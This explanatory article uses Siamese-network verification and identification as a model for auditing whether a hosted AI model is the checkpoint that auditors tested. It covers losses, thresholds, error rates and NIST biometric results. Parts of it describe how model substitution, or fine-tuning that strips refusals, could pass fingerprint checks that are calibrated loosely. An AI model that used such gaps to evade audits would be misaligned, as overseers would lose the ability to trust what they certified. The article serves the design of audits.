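# Siamese verification and identification as a model for checking that a deployed AI model is the audited checkpoint

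## What is a Siamese network, and what is it being borrowed to check?

A Siamese network is a neural network that compares two inputs. It turns each input into a list of numbers and measures the distance between the two lists. A short distance suggests that the inputs are of the same kind, such as two signatures by one person or two photographs of one face. Engineers have built such networks since the early 1990s. The same kind of comparison may help show that the artificial intelligence (AI) model a company offers to the public is the one an auditor tested.

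### The tested model and the public one

In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, the journalist Krywko describes independent auditors as an emerging part of plans to rein in the most advanced AI. An auditor tests one saved version of a model. Apollo Research, which does such testing, writes in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that until recently this was often the final version, shortly before release. The public then uses a service that runs on the company's computers under the model's name, and the company can change that service at any time. In *Safety Cases We Can Check Together*, Tang (2026) complains that no outsider can confirm that the tested system is the one in use.

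A security report on ordinary software can cite a hash, a short string computed from the program's file, which anyone can recompute to check that they have the same file. The public has no comparable check for hosted AI models. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, point out that a statement such as "this model is safe" claims both that somebody evaluated a particular system and found it safe, and that people who use the model under that name reach the same system. An audit can be right about the first claim without supporting the second. Even so, the EU's AI Act and similar laws treat an audit as informative until the provider declares a change.

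Ordinary maintenance is enough to break the link between the audited model and the deployed one. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and users noticed that it had become oddly agreeable. OpenAI withdrew the update within four days. The model's name stayed the same throughout, so researchers who had tested it a few days earlier could not know whether their results still held. In December 2025 reports emerged that Grok, xAI's model, could generate sexualised images of minors. Regulators in several jurisdictions acted, but Ristea and Mavroudis note that it remains unclear which version produced the images and which version xAI deployed to fix the problem.

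Providers attach labels to their models, and Ristea and Mavroudis tested the most detailed one they could find, a string that OpenAI returned with each answer and that was supposed to identify the configuration behind it. Between March and May 2026, they sent one fixed prompt, with fixed settings, 11,600 times to each of six OpenAI model names. The number of different strings per name ranged from 37, for a dated snapshot that users take to be frozen, to 223. No string accounted for more than 18.8% of the answers under any name. An auditor therefore can't use the string to tie a finding to a system. The variation doesn't show that OpenAI kept changing the models, because a change of hardware or serving software might also alter the string, and OpenAI has not published its exact meaning.

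A second reason to check is possible dishonesty. Many customers reach a model through a reseller, and the reseller can save money by serving a cheaper model, or a degraded copy, under the claimed model's name. Auditors call this substitution.

### What there is to compare

A language model consists mostly of weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one moment, and the audited checkpoint is the copy the auditor evaluated. Developers can change the weights after the audit, for example by fine-tuning or quantizing the model. Fine-tuning is further training, usually brief, that alters the model's behaviour. Quantization stores the weights or computes with them at lower numerical precision, so the model needs fewer computing resources to run, but its answers shift a little.

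The model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the logarithm of such a probability is called a log-probability. The serving software then picks a token, and a setting called the sampling temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0 the software takes the most probable token, and at temperature 1 it samples from the model's probabilities. The same model can therefore give different answers to the same question, which makes comparing answers harder than comparing files.

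Customers send prompts and receive answers through an API (application programming interface), which connects their programs to the provider's. The service they reach includes more than a checkpoint. *Ventor-QTest* (2026), a method for checking such services, tests a "served model instance", which consists of the model family, the checkpoint, the precision, the sampling settings and the behaviour of the API itself. Hidden instructions, called a system prompt, can also change what an instance does. These other factors matter to anyone who wants to rerun the auditor's tests and compare the scores. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) traces a test result through several stages, including running the model and scoring its answers, and a fault at any stage can change the score even if the checkpoint is the same.

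How much an auditor can do depends on access. An auditor who has the weights can examine them directly. *KBF* (2026), another auditing method, assumes the auditor sees only the model's answers and has no access to the weights, raw token scores, training data, serving code or records of which machine handled the request. Some APIs fall in between and return log-probabilities along with the text.

An auditor can compare hashes to check whether the deployed weights are identical to the audited ones, but only if they can read both files. This test is also too strict if the provider has quantized the model, because the hash then changes completely even when the behaviour hardly changes. The Siamese approach is attractive because it measures a distance, which can show that two things are nearly the same.

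### How the network compares two inputs

Suppose a border guard wants to know whether a traveller's face matches a passport photograph. The network f turns the live picture A into an embedding f(A), a vector of perhaps a hundred numbers. A second copy of the network, with the same weights, turns the passport picture B into f(B). The system computes the distance d between the two vectors, usually the straight-line distance, and declares a match if d is below a chosen threshold t. *How Far is Too Far?* (Viotto, Samonek and colleagues, 2026) gives this rule, d(f(A), f(B)) < t, as the standard one for verification.

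Because the two sides share weights, a picture gets the same embedding whichever side it enters, so the distance from A to B equals the distance from B to A. Sharing weights also means that one copy of the network is enough after training. The operator can embed the passport picture in advance, store the result, and later embed only the new picture. Storing the reference is called enrolment, and the stored embedding is called the template.

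None of this works until training has arranged the embeddings so that distance means something. One common recipe uses pairs of examples with a label y, where y = 1 means "same" and y = 0 means "different". Training adjusts the weights to reduce the contrastive loss:

y·d² + (1 − y)·max(0, m − d)²

The number m is the margin, which the designer picks. *Dimensionality Reduction by Learning an Invariant Mapping* (Hadsell, Chopra and LeCun, 2006) introduced this form with the labels reversed and a factor of ½ on each term. The factor does not affect which weights are best. *One-Shot Identification with different neural network approaches* (Mohr and Frochte, 2026) uses the labels as they are here.

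Suppose each embedding has two numbers and the margin m is 2. Picture A lands at (1, 2) and picture B at (1.3, 2.4), so d = √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5. If the pair is labeled "same", the loss is 0.5² = 0.25, and training pulls the points slightly closer. If it is labeled "different", the loss is (2 − 0.5)² = 2.25, and training pushes them apart. A third picture, C, lands at (4, 6), at distance 5 from A. If A and C show different people, the loss is zero because the points are already farther apart than the margin. Hadsell and colleagues compare the two terms to springs. One kind pulls similar points together from any distance, while the other pushes dissimilar points apart only when they are closer than m. Both terms are necessary because, with "same" pairs alone, the network could bring the loss to zero by sending every input to a single point, and it would then match everybody with everybody.

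The other common recipe uses three examples at a time: an anchor a, a positive p of the same identity, and a negative n of a different one. The triplet loss, in the form that Viotto and colleagues use, is

max(0, m + d(a,p) − d(a,n))

The loss reaches zero once the negative is at least m further from the anchor than the positive is. For example, if the anchor is at (0, 0), the positive at (0.6, 0.8) and the negative at (0.9, 1.2), the distances from the anchor are 1 and 1.5. With m = 1 the loss is 1 + 1 − 1.5 = 0.5, so these points still contribute to training. If the negative moves to (1.8, 2.4), at distance 3, the sum becomes −1 and the formula sets the loss to zero. Some versions square the distances, which can change the result. With the same margin, the original three points would then give 1 + 1 − 2.25 = −0.25, so the loss would already be zero.

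The contrastive loss pushes the distance between every "same" pair towards zero. The triplet loss only requires a photograph to be closer to another of the same person than to one of a different person, by at least the margin, so photographs of one person may stay spread out. In both cases the margin is a training setting, and the threshold t is a separate choice made after training.

### From signatures to faces

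*Signature Verification using a "Siamese" Time Delay Neural Network* (Bromley, Guyon and colleagues, 1994) describes the first Siamese network, developed at AT&T Bell Laboratories to check signatures written on pen tablets. The researchers wanted a template of at most 80 bytes, small enough for the magnetic strip of a credit card. They trained two identical sub-networks on pairs of signatures. Half the pairs were two genuine signatures, 40% paired a genuine signature with a deliberate forgery, and 10% paired one with another person's ordinary signature. For each customer, they then built a model from the embeddings of the last six signatures and accepted a new signature if its embedding was close enough. With the threshold set to catch 80% of forgeries, the best network accepted 95.5% of genuine signatures. Some errors came from people who signed inconsistently, leaving out letters or adding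 strokes. No template fits such people well, and a served model whose answers vary randomly presents a similar difficulty.

*Learning a Similarity Metric Discriminatively, with Application to Face Verification* (Chopra, Hadsell and LeCun, 2005) applied the design to faces, using a loss with an exponential term where later versions used a margin. Its advance was to test on people the network had never seen in training. Unlike an ordinary classifier, a learned distance doesn't need examples of every category in advance. An auditor would also need a method that works without them, since next year's models don't exist yet. The results depended heavily on how much the pictures of one person varied. At a threshold that accepted 10% of impostor pairs, the system rejected no genuine pairs in a small, tidy collection of faces, but it rejected 11% of genuine pairs in a collection where people wore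 sunglasses and scarves.

Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin (2015), in *FaceNet*, applied the method at industrial scale at Google. They trained on between 100 and 200 million face images of about 8 million people, used the triplet loss with squared distances and a margin of 0.2, and reduced each face to 128 numbers. Most random triplets already satisfy the loss, and training on them changes nothing, so they searched each batch for difficult negatives. The system reached 99.63% accuracy on Labeled Faces in the Wild, then the standard test. The same embedding was used for verification, which checks whether a face matches one claimed identity, and for identification, which searches for a face among many enrolled ones and fails in different ways.

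### The analogy

Applied to AI models, the scheme looks like this.

| Face verification | Model audit |
|---|---|
| Template: the stored embedding of an enrolled face | A fingerprint of the audited checkpoint, that is, a signature computed from its weights, internal activations or answers |
| New sample: a fresh photograph | The same kind of fingerprint, taken from the deployed model |
| Claimed identity: the name in the passport | The provider's statement that the service runs the audited checkpoint |
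| Decision: accept if the distance is below the threshold | The same |
| Training pairs labelled "same": photographs of one person | Pairs of models, or of sets of answers, that somebody has decided to count as one model |

The check can make a false acceptance, where a different or modified model passes as the audited one, or a false rejection, where a faithful copy is flagged.

Researchers already audit models in roughly this way. *CertClaim* (2026) describes two stages that existing methods share, in which the auditor collects answers from the claimed model, then puts the same questions to the suspect service and compares. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) compares the service with a "certified reference model", which serves as the template. The protocol in Bruckner's *One Token Is Enough* (2026) is the closest match to biometrics. The auditor enrols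 a model by repeatedly asking a trusted copy for trivial one-word answers, such as a random number between 1 and 100. Each model departs from randomness in its own way, so the pattern of answers works as a fingerprint. The auditor then questions the suspect service and accepts the claim if the distance between the two patterns does not exceed a threshold. Bruckner tests the protocol as one would test a face scanner, with genuine trials (two halves of one model's answers) and impostor trials (answers from two different models).

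There are two gaps between this protocol and the full analogy. The first concerns the template, for which Bruckner suggests using the vendor's own API as the trusted copy. That is sensible for a customer who suspects a reseller, but it doesn't show whether the vendor itself serves the model the auditor tested. To check that, the auditor would have to take the fingerprint during the audit.

The second gap is that the protocol contains no Siamese network. Its distance is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a fixed formula for comparing two distributions, which is not learned from pairs labelled "same" and "different". A true Siamese network learns from those labels which differences to ignore, as an experiment by Hadsell and colleagues shows. They took images of handwritten 4s and 9s and added copies shifted a few pixels to the left or right. When they labelled images as similar according to their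 raw pixels, the network sorted the digits into five separate clusters, one for each position. When they also labelled the shifted copies as similar, the clusters disappeared and the shifted versions of a digit landed close together, because the network had learned to ignore position. *Deep metric learning using Triplet network* (2014) gives the example of two people, who count as similar in a collection of random objects but as different in a collection of people.

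Whoever trains such a network to compare AI models has to decide first which changes leave a model "the same". If the trainer labels quantized copies as "same", the network will tend to miss quantization. Labeling fine-tuned copies that way will tend to make the network miss fine-tuning too, including the kind that removes a model's refusals of dangerous requests.

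## How does verifying one claimed identity differ from identifying one among many?

A trained network only supplies distances, so someone has to choose a rule for turning them into an answer, and the right rule depends on the question. A border guard checking whether a traveller is the person named in the passport is verifying a claimed identity, while a detective trying to name a stranger in a photograph is identifying one person among many. Both tasks can use the same embedding, but a system that does identification well may do verification badly.

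### Three rules for the same distances

Verification checks whether the distance between the sample and the claimed identity's template is below the threshold t. Identification compares the sample with every template enrolled in a gallery. Closed-set identification assumes that the gallery contains the right answer, so it returns the nearest template, however far away. Open-set identification returns the nearest template only if its distance is below t, and otherwise reports no match.

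Suppose a gallery holds templates for three AI models, with A at (0, 0), B at (1.5, 0) and C at (0, 4), and the threshold is 1. A is the audited checkpoint, and two services claim to run it. Service 1's fingerprint is at (−0.9, −1.2) and service 2's is at (0.9, 0).

| Rule | Service 1 (distances to A, B, C: 1.5, 2.7, 5.3) | Service 2 (distances to A, B, C: 0.9, 0.6, 4.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Verification of the claim "this is A" | Reject | Accept |
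| Closed-set identification | A | B |
| Open-set identification | None of these | B |

Service 1 fails verification, but closed-set identification still labels it A because the other templates are even farther away. Service 2 passes verification even though B is a closer match, because verification doesn't compare the service with B. This could easily happen if A and B were successive versions of one model.

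Face recognition software often reports a similarity score instead of a distance, so a match is a score above the threshold. The system's owner sets the threshold to implement a policy, as Grother (2026) points out in *Face Recognition*, a talk from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A paper's decision rule shows whether the task is verification or identification more reliably than the name the paper gives it. Mohr and Frochte, for example, use "one-shot identification" for deciding whether two images show the same object, which is verification.

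### The errors each rule can make

A verification system makes a false match when it accepts a sample from somebody other than the claimed person, and a false non-match when it rejects the claimed person. *EDITH* (Ibtehaz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2021), a paper on recognising people by their heartbeats, uses the usual definitions of the error rates. The false acceptance rate is the share of impostor trials in which the impostor is accepted, and the false rejection rate is the share of genuine trials in which the user is rejected. Neither rate depends on how common impostors are. When the system checks deployed models, a false acceptance rate of 1% therefore doesn't mean that 1% of accepted models are fakes, since all of them would be fakes if every provider cheated.

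Identification is measured with different error rates than verification. Neurotechnology's *FRVT 1:N Identification*, a software vendor's account of NIST's tests, defines the false positive identification rate (FPIR) as the share of searches for people who are not enrolled that return at least one candidate past the threshold. The false negative identification rate (FNIR) is the share of searches for enrolled people that fail to return the right person past the threshold. If the system uses no threshold, FNIR is the share of those searches that fail to rank the right person first.

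An auditor could use a search to check a provider's claim, accepting it if the search returns the claimed name. A false acceptance would then occur when the search identifies a changed model as the audited checkpoint. FPIR is a poor measure of this because it includes unknown models that the search identifies as some other model, whose claims the auditor would reject, and leaves out enrolled models that the search mistakes for the audited one.

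| For an auditor | In face verification | In face search | In many auditing papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| False acceptance: a different or modified model passes | False match | False positive identification, if the search returns the claimed name | False negative |
| False rejection: a faithful copy is flagged | False non-match | False negative identification | False positive, or false alarm |

The last column reverses the biometric terms. Many auditing papers use a statistical test whose null hypothesis, the assumption kept unless the evidence contradicts it, is that the provider is honest. A "positive" result is then an accusation, and a "false positive" is an accusation against a provider who served the right model. In biometrics, a positive is a match. *A Framework for Improving the Performance of Verification Algorithms* (Arandelović, 2014), for example, describes a face system with a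 false positive rate of 0.5%, which means that it admits 5 of every 1,000 intruders.

A reader who brings the biometric meaning to an auditing paper may therefore mistake a low false positive rate for evidence that modified models rarely pass. The relevant measure is the test's power, the probability that it flags a model that differs from the audited checkpoint. The false acceptance rate is one minus the power.

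### Why a larger gallery produces more false matches

Let f be the false match rate of one comparison (a probability here, where f earlier stood for the network). Suppose an auditor searches a gallery of N templates for a model that isn't in it. Each comparison avoids a false match with probability 1 − f. If the comparisons are independent, all N avoid one with probability (1 − f)^N. The chance of at least one false match is therefore

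1 − (1 − f)^N

With f = 1% and 42 enrolled models, this comes to 1 − 0.99^42, or about 34%. With f = 0.1% and 1,000 enrolled models, it is about 63%, so a comparison ten times as accurate does worse in the larger gallery. NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* (2022) gives the same formula for FPIR and a shortcut, N times f, that works when f is far below 1/N. In these two cases the shortcut gives 42% and 100%, which are too high, but N times f is still the expected number of false matches per search.

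Ibtehaz and colleagues report an equal error rate of 1.29% for the heartbeat system, which means that false acceptances and false rejections each occur at a rate of 1.29% when the threshold is set to make the two rates equal. That may be tolerable for checking one person's claim. But if somebody compared a stranger with all 90 people in the database at the same threshold, the formula with f = 1.29% gives a 69% chance of at least one false match.

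The formula assumes that the comparisons are independent and all have the same f. Galleries of AI models probably break both assumptions, because many models descend from a few ancestors. If all 42 templates were identical, a stranger would match all of them or none, and the chance of a false match would stay at 1%.

Unequal rates matter more. NIST handles them by dividing the gallery into groups, giving each group its own rate, and multiplying together each group's chance of producing no false match. If 10 of the 42 templates belong to the unknown model's family, with f = 5%, and the other 32 have f = 0.1%, the chance of a false match is 1 − 0.95^10 × 0.999^32, or about 42%. For a model unrelated to any of the 42, with f = 0.1% throughout, the chance is about 4%.

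Faces show even larger differences. In one chart that Grother presents, with the threshold set to produce false positives in 0.2% of searches, the false positive rate was about 1 in 16 for East Asian women and about 1 in 1,300 for East European men. An average over all searches would hide this difference. An average over all AI models could likewise hide a high error rate for very close relatives of the audited checkpoint, such as modified copies of it.

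The formula also has exceptions. Most face search programs compare the sample with each template separately, but NIST notes that a significant minority do not. Some adjust their scores to keep FPIR constant as the gallery grows. Only trial searches can measure the error rates of such programs.

### What NIST measures

NIST runs developers' software on photographs that it keeps private. In its one-to-one test, it sets the same false match rate for every program and reports the resulting false non-match rate. Neurotechnology's *FRTE 1:1 Verification* summarises the results as of 19 October 2026 and counts 451 developers. Neurotechnology is a competitor, but the figures below are the best and the median among all developers with a result in each test.

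| Photographs compared | Fixed false match rate | Best false non-match rate | Median false non-match rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visa photograph with border webcam | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.14% | 0.78% |
| The same, with heads turned at least 45° apart | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.24% | 3.85% |
| Two border webcam pictures | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.28% | 4.70% |
| Two police mugshots | 1 in 100,000 | 0.20% | 0.44% |
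| Border webcam with unattended kiosk | 1 in 100,000 | 3.34% | 13.17% |

At the same false match rate, the best error rate for the kiosk photographs is almost 17 times that for mugshots. The kiosk photographs are taken without supervision and often show a face tilted down or partly cut off. An accuracy figure for verification therefore means little without both the false match rate and the conditions in which the samples were taken.

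The one-to-many test uses many more comparisons per decision. Neurotechnology reports that in the March 2023 results, the best program searched a gallery of 12 million people and missed 0.12% of those enrolled, at a threshold where 0.3% of searches for people outside the gallery wrongly returned a match. Programs have improved since then. The vendor IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced in August that it had cut its errors in the visa-border search test by more than 40% since its 2025 entry.

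The similar miss rates of 0.14% for verification and 0.12% for search don't show that the tasks are equally hard, because they come from different years and test sets and were measured at very different thresholds. By the formula, an FPIR of 0.3% in a gallery of 12 million requires a false match rate of about 1 in 4 billion per comparison, which is 4,000 times as strict as the rate of 1 in a million in the visa-border verification test. At the verification test's rate, searching the gallery for someone who isn't in it would return 12 wrong people on average.

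A model audit that checks one claim doesn't need such an extreme threshold. A fingerprint with a 1% false match rate could be useful for verification but far too unreliable for finding a model among thousands.

The impostors in NIST's ordinary tests are other people who make no effort to pass as the claimed person. Grother names twins and siblings as one reason some false matches score as high as genuine ones. A false match rate of one in a million among the general population offers little protection against an identical twin. Auditors often face a similar problem, because the model they need to reject is the audited checkpoint after a little more training.

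### Why a closed-set search always returns a name

A closed-set search returns the nearest template in the gallery even when the person isn't enrolled. Grother puts the false alarm rate in that situation at 100% for a face search that returns a fixed number of candidates. A human reviewer has to notice that all the candidates are wrong, and may miss it. His talk includes the cases of Robert Williams in Michigan and Nijeer Parks in New Jersey, whom police arrested after searches on photographs of other men returned them as candidates.

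The usual test of closed-set identification cannot reveal this weakness because every sample comes from somebody in the gallery, so "none of these" is never the right answer. A program can score 99% by telling the enrolled people apart, even if it would accept every stranger as one of them.

Even when the person being searched for is enrolled, ranking them first is easier than being sure the match is correct. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) found that the most accurate programs failed to rank the right person first in only about 0.1% of searches among 12 million people. Yet for at least 5% of the images, the right person often came first with a score no better than those of false matches. An automatic gate can't rely on such a result, though a detective can still use it.

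NIST's iris tests show how limiting false positives can make a search miss more enrolled people. In results from May 2026, with 500,000 people enrolled, one program using a single eye failed to rank the right person first in 0.83% of searches. With a threshold that allowed false positives in only 1% of searches for people who weren't enrolled, it missed 1.2% of enrolled people. When the limit was 0.1%, it missed 11.3%. With both eyes, the corresponding figures were 0.37%, 0.51% and 0.61%. More evidence per sample greatly reduced misses at the stricter threshold, which is encouraging for auditors, who can usually ask a model more questions.

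In the heartbeat study, Ibtehaz and colleagues' system named the right person out of 90 in 96.2% of tests with one heartbeat and in all of them with three. Its verification version still had an equal error rate of 1.29%. The two results aren't exactly comparable, because the identification network was trained on the people it had to name, while the verification network was tested on people who weren't in its training data. An auditor who has to recognise a newly modified model is in the same position as the verification network.

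Some researchers try to add the missing "none of these" answer after the search. *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* (2025) proposes a method for galleries that hold several photographs of each person. It checks where the top-ranked person's other photographs ranked in the same search. If that person is the one in the new picture, their other photographs should also rank high, whereas a chance lookalike may rank first because of a single photograph. The method can be used without knowing in advance how many searches will be for people who aren't in the gallery.

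### Which question an auditor is asking

Checking whether a deployed model is the certified checkpoint is a verification problem. The provider makes one claim and the auditor checks it against one template, so the number of other models doesn't affect the decision. Beforehand, the auditor can use other models as impostors to measure how often a given threshold wrongly accepts them.

"Which model is behind this API?" is an identification question. It is normally open-set, since the service may run a private model or one released last week. Tools such as LLMmap and FLIPS address this question by identifying a model from its answers.

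Suppose a provider fine-tunes the audited checkpoint so that it no longer refuses dangerous requests. The gallery has no template for the new version, and the nearest one is probably the original, so a closed-set search would return the audited model's name. That helps somebody who wants to know which model the new version descends from, but for the auditor it is a false acceptance. Enrolling modified versions as separate templates helps only with modifications that somebody thought to enrol.

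Identification becomes useful to the auditor once a service has failed verification. For instance, a search may suggest that the provider has switched to a smaller model from the same family, which the auditor can then test. A wrong candidate at this stage wastes some time, whereas a wrong match during verification could let a modified model through.

Repeating verification across many services creates a version of the gallery problem. If 42 resellers all serve the audited checkpoint and the test has a 1% false rejection rate, the chance of wrongly flagging at least one is again about 34%, provided the tests are independent. An auditor should therefore retest any service that fails, using new questions, before accusing anyone of substitution.

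## How is the distance threshold set, and when does it stop working?

The threshold determines how many genuine pairs a verification system rejects and how many impostors it accepts. To choose one, an engineer collects labelled pairs, measures the distance within each pair, and plots the distributions of distances for "same" and "different" pairs. The "same" distances are generally smaller, but the two distributions usually overlap because two photographs of one person can differ more than photographs of two lookalikes. When they overlap, no threshold separates them perfectly, and raising the threshold lets in more genuine pairs but also more impostors.

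### Trading one error for the other

Suppose distances within "same" pairs follow a bell curve centred on 0.6 and distances within "different" pairs follow one centred on 1.2, each with a standard deviation of 0.15.

| Threshold | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 15.9% | 0.13% |
| 0.90 | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 0.75 | 0.13% | 15.9% |
| 0.64 | 0.01% | 39% |

This system's equal error rate is 2.3%, at a threshold of 0.90. The equal error rate is a convenient summary, but using its threshold means treating false acceptances and false rejections as equally bad. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows the other possible trade-offs by plotting, for each threshold, the share of genuine pairs that the system accepts against the share of impostor pairs that it accepts. *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), a study of face verification, traces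 the curve with 201 thresholds and also reports how many genuine pairs are accepted when the false acceptance rate is 10%, 1% or 0.1%.

Official standards set a low false match rate and then limit false non-matches. *Position* (2026), a paper on age estimation, collects several of these standards. US federal guidelines for proving identity and the FIDO Alliance, which certifies biometric login devices, both allow 1 false match in 10,000, with fewer than 5% false non-matches. The EU's border system allows 1 false match in 2,000, with fewer than 1% false non-matches. The system in the table would fail all of these standards, since it rejects 39% of genuine pairs at 1 in 10,000 and about 24% at 1 in 2,000.

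Researchers who compare AI models often give the two errors equal weight instead. When testing one rival method, *KBF* pools all the similarity scores and takes the "Youden-optimal" threshold, which maximizes the share of genuine pairs accepted minus the share of impostor pairs accepted. In the example above, that threshold is again 0.90. Other rules start from honest behaviour. One, used on real APIs, sets the cutoff at 1.25 times a baseline distance. TOPLOC, a method for checking a provider's computations, calibrates a single global threshold across honest deployments. These rules control false rejections, but the auditor still has to measure how many modified models get through.

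### A comparison of threshold rules

Viotto and colleagues tested how much the choice of rule matters for Siamese networks on four datasets of handwritten digits (MNIST), small pictures of ten kinds of object (CIFAR-10), faces (Labeled Faces in the Wild, LFW) and parked cars (PKLot). For the cars, they ran three tests, each time training on two camera views and testing on the third.

They trained every network on triplets with a margin of 1 and scaled each embedding to length 1, so no two embeddings could be more than 2 apart. They held back 30% of the training data for setting thresholds, then compared these rules:

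- **Equal error rate:** the threshold at which the two error rates match on the held-back pairs. This needs labels.
- **Margin:** the training margin itself, so t = 1.
- **Valley:** the lowest point between the two peaks of a curve made of two bell curves, fitted to all the held-back distances. This needs no labels.
- **Updated valley:** the same, but recomputed during the test after every 64 new distances, from the latest 1,024.

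The table gives the accuracy on test sets with equal numbers of "same" and "different" pairs, averaged over five runs, with the threshold in brackets.

| Test | Equal error rate | Margin | Valley | Updated valley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.99 (1.14) | 0.99 (1) | 0.99 (0.43) | 0.99 (0.45) |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.90 (1.11) | 0.90 (1) | 0.87 (0.45) | 0.88 (0.69) |
| LFW | 0.86 (1.20) | 0.84 (1) | 0.86 (1.28) | 0.86 (1.28) |
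| PKLot 1 | 0.96 (0.85) | 0.93 (1) | 0.92 (1.04) | 0.97 (0.73) |
| PKLot 2 | 0.95 (1.05) | 0.96 (1) | 0.94 (1.12) | 0.96 (0.89) |
| PKLot 3 | 0.98 (0.97) | 0.98 (1) | 0.97 (0.78) | 0.98 (1.02) |
| Average | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.94 |

The updated valley matched the equal error rate rule without using labels. Most of its gain over the fixed valley came from the first car test, where the threshold from the familiar cameras was too loose for the new camera. Lowering the threshold from 1.04 to an average of 0.73 raised accuracy from 0.92 to 0.97.

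The margin rule did well only because the embeddings had a fixed length. When Viotto and colleagues removed that constraint, its accuracy fell to 0.50, no better than chance, while the other rules averaged 0.95. A "same" distance of 3 and a "different" distance of 5 satisfy the triplet loss as well as 0.2 and 1.3 do. The rule probably rejected nearly every pair because, without a limit on scale, even "same" pairs were more than 1 apart.

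In a further test, nine pairs in ten were "same". The researchers reported balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two kinds of pair, which was 0.96 for the updated valley and 0.95 for the equal error rate rule. These figures deserve some caution because balanced accuracy shouldn't depend on the mix of pairs, yet on CIFAR-10 the equal error rate rule scored 1.00 in this test and 0.90 in the earlier one.

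An auditor could hardly use the updated valley without changing it. If almost every provider is honest, there are too few "different" pairs to form a second hump, and Viotto and colleagues acknowledge that the method may fail in that case. A dishonest provider's answers would also influence the threshold used to judge that provider.

### What average accuracy leaves out

A certifier cares most about false acceptances, which are rare and barely affect accuracy on balanced pairs. The MNIST test had 10,000 pairs, about 5,000 of them "different", so an accuracy of 0.99 means roughly 100 errors. The false acceptance rate could be anywhere from zero, if none of those errors were false acceptances, to about 2%, if all of them were. Accuracy can even be higher at the threshold that is worse for the certifier. In the bell-curve example, it is 97.7% at a threshold of 0.90 and 92% at 0.75, but the 0.90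 threshold accepts 17 times as many impostors.

On MNIST, thresholds of 1.14 and 0.43 scored equally well because few test distances fell between them. A lightly modified AI model could easily fall in such a gap. At a distance of 0.8, it would pass under the 1.14 threshold and fail under the 0.43 threshold, and the test scores are no basis for choosing between them.

The area under the ROC curve, another popular summary, has the same weakness. It equals the probability that a random genuine pair looks more alike than a random impostor pair. *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used fingerprints computed from the weights of AI models to compare 30 related pairs with 90 unrelated ones. Changing one setting of the method lowered the area only from 0.987 to 0.978, but at a false acceptance rate of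 1%, the share of related pairs accepted fell from 83% to 43%.

Precision, the share of accepted models that should have been accepted, can also make a method look better than it is. *AttnDiff* (2026) tests a fingerprint on 36 models derived from Llama-2-7B and 33 unrelated ones. At a threshold of 0.25, the method accepts all the derived models with a precision of 0.82, which means it also accepts 8 of the 33 unrelated models, or 24%.

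### Why a strict threshold is hard to calibrate

A natural way to set the threshold is to choose a low false acceptance rate and find the distance that produces it. Arandelović explains that this is difficult because a low rate depends on the few impostor pairs that lie closest together, while most of the calibration data is far from the threshold. In an experiment with face videos of 100 people, a single threshold meant to admit 0.5% of impostors admitted 1.52% in new recordings. When the target was 0.05%, the rate was 0.19%, almost four times the target.

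Arandelović argues for a separate threshold for each person because an unusual face has fewer lookalikes, but this leaves even less data for setting each threshold. Each person could be compared with only 99 others, too few to measure a false acceptance rate of 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000. The threshold therefore had to lie below the smallest distance observed for that person. Simple interpolation between zero and that distance put the threshold at about a twentieth of the distance, which admitted no impostors but made the system far too strict.

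Fitting a smooth curve to all the distances and reading the threshold off its tail worked much better, with an actual rate of 0.06% for the 0.05% target. An auditor could fit a curve for each audited checkpoint, because the provider says which one it is running. The result would hold only if the distances for future impostors followed the same curve, and those for a copy of the checkpoint with a little extra training probably wouldn't.

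### Why a threshold fails on new cases

It is good practice to measure errors on identities that were not used to set the threshold. *On the Capacity of Distinguishable Synthetic Identity Generation under Face Verification* (2026) keeps these two groups of identities separate, and treats the use of a threshold from another dataset as a different case, "threshold transfer".

A threshold may stop working when the population or the conditions change. *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison* (Geradts, 2026) tested eight face recognition systems, mostly on synthetic faces. With one threshold for everyone, false match rates hardly differed between ancestry groups on passport photographs. On simulated CCTV and video, South and Southeast Asian faces had two to three times the average false match rate, while European faces had almost no false matches, a difference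 that a check on good pictures alone would have missed.

Setting a separate threshold for each group would hide differences in error rates between groups. *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2026) follows an international standard that recommends using one threshold for all groups and reporting error rates for each. The paper warns that choosing the best threshold for each group makes a system look fairer than it is.

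Zhang, An and colleagues (2023) point out in *Learning for Transductive Threshold Calibration in Open-World Recognition* that networks also tend to embed unfamiliar kinds of thing less compactly than those they trained on. "Same" pairs then lie farther apart, and an old threshold rejects more of them. Next year's AI models would be unfamiliar in this way. The researchers used a standard calibration method on car photographs to predict the rates at which a network would correctly accept "same" pairs and reject "different" ones. Averaged over all thresholds, the errors in the two predictions added up to 1.4 percentage points when calibration and test pictures were alike, and 4.9 points when the test pictures had a zoom blur. The researchers' own method adapts to the unlabelled test pictures, but its error also rose, from 0.5 to 3.9 points.

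Some identities also vary more than others. In *Threshold-Consistent Margin Loss for Open-World Deep Metric Learning*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2023) give the example of online shopping, where a threshold that works for coats may return many wrong T-shirts. They measure the problem by scoring every class at each threshold d:

U(d) = 2ab / (a + b)

Here a is the share of "different" pairs that the system rejects, and b is the share of "same" pairs that it accepts. The inconsistency score is the average squared gap between each class's U and the overall U, across a chosen range of thresholds. Consistency rose with accuracy among weak networks but fell with it among the most accurate ones. A better network may therefore need more care with its threshold.

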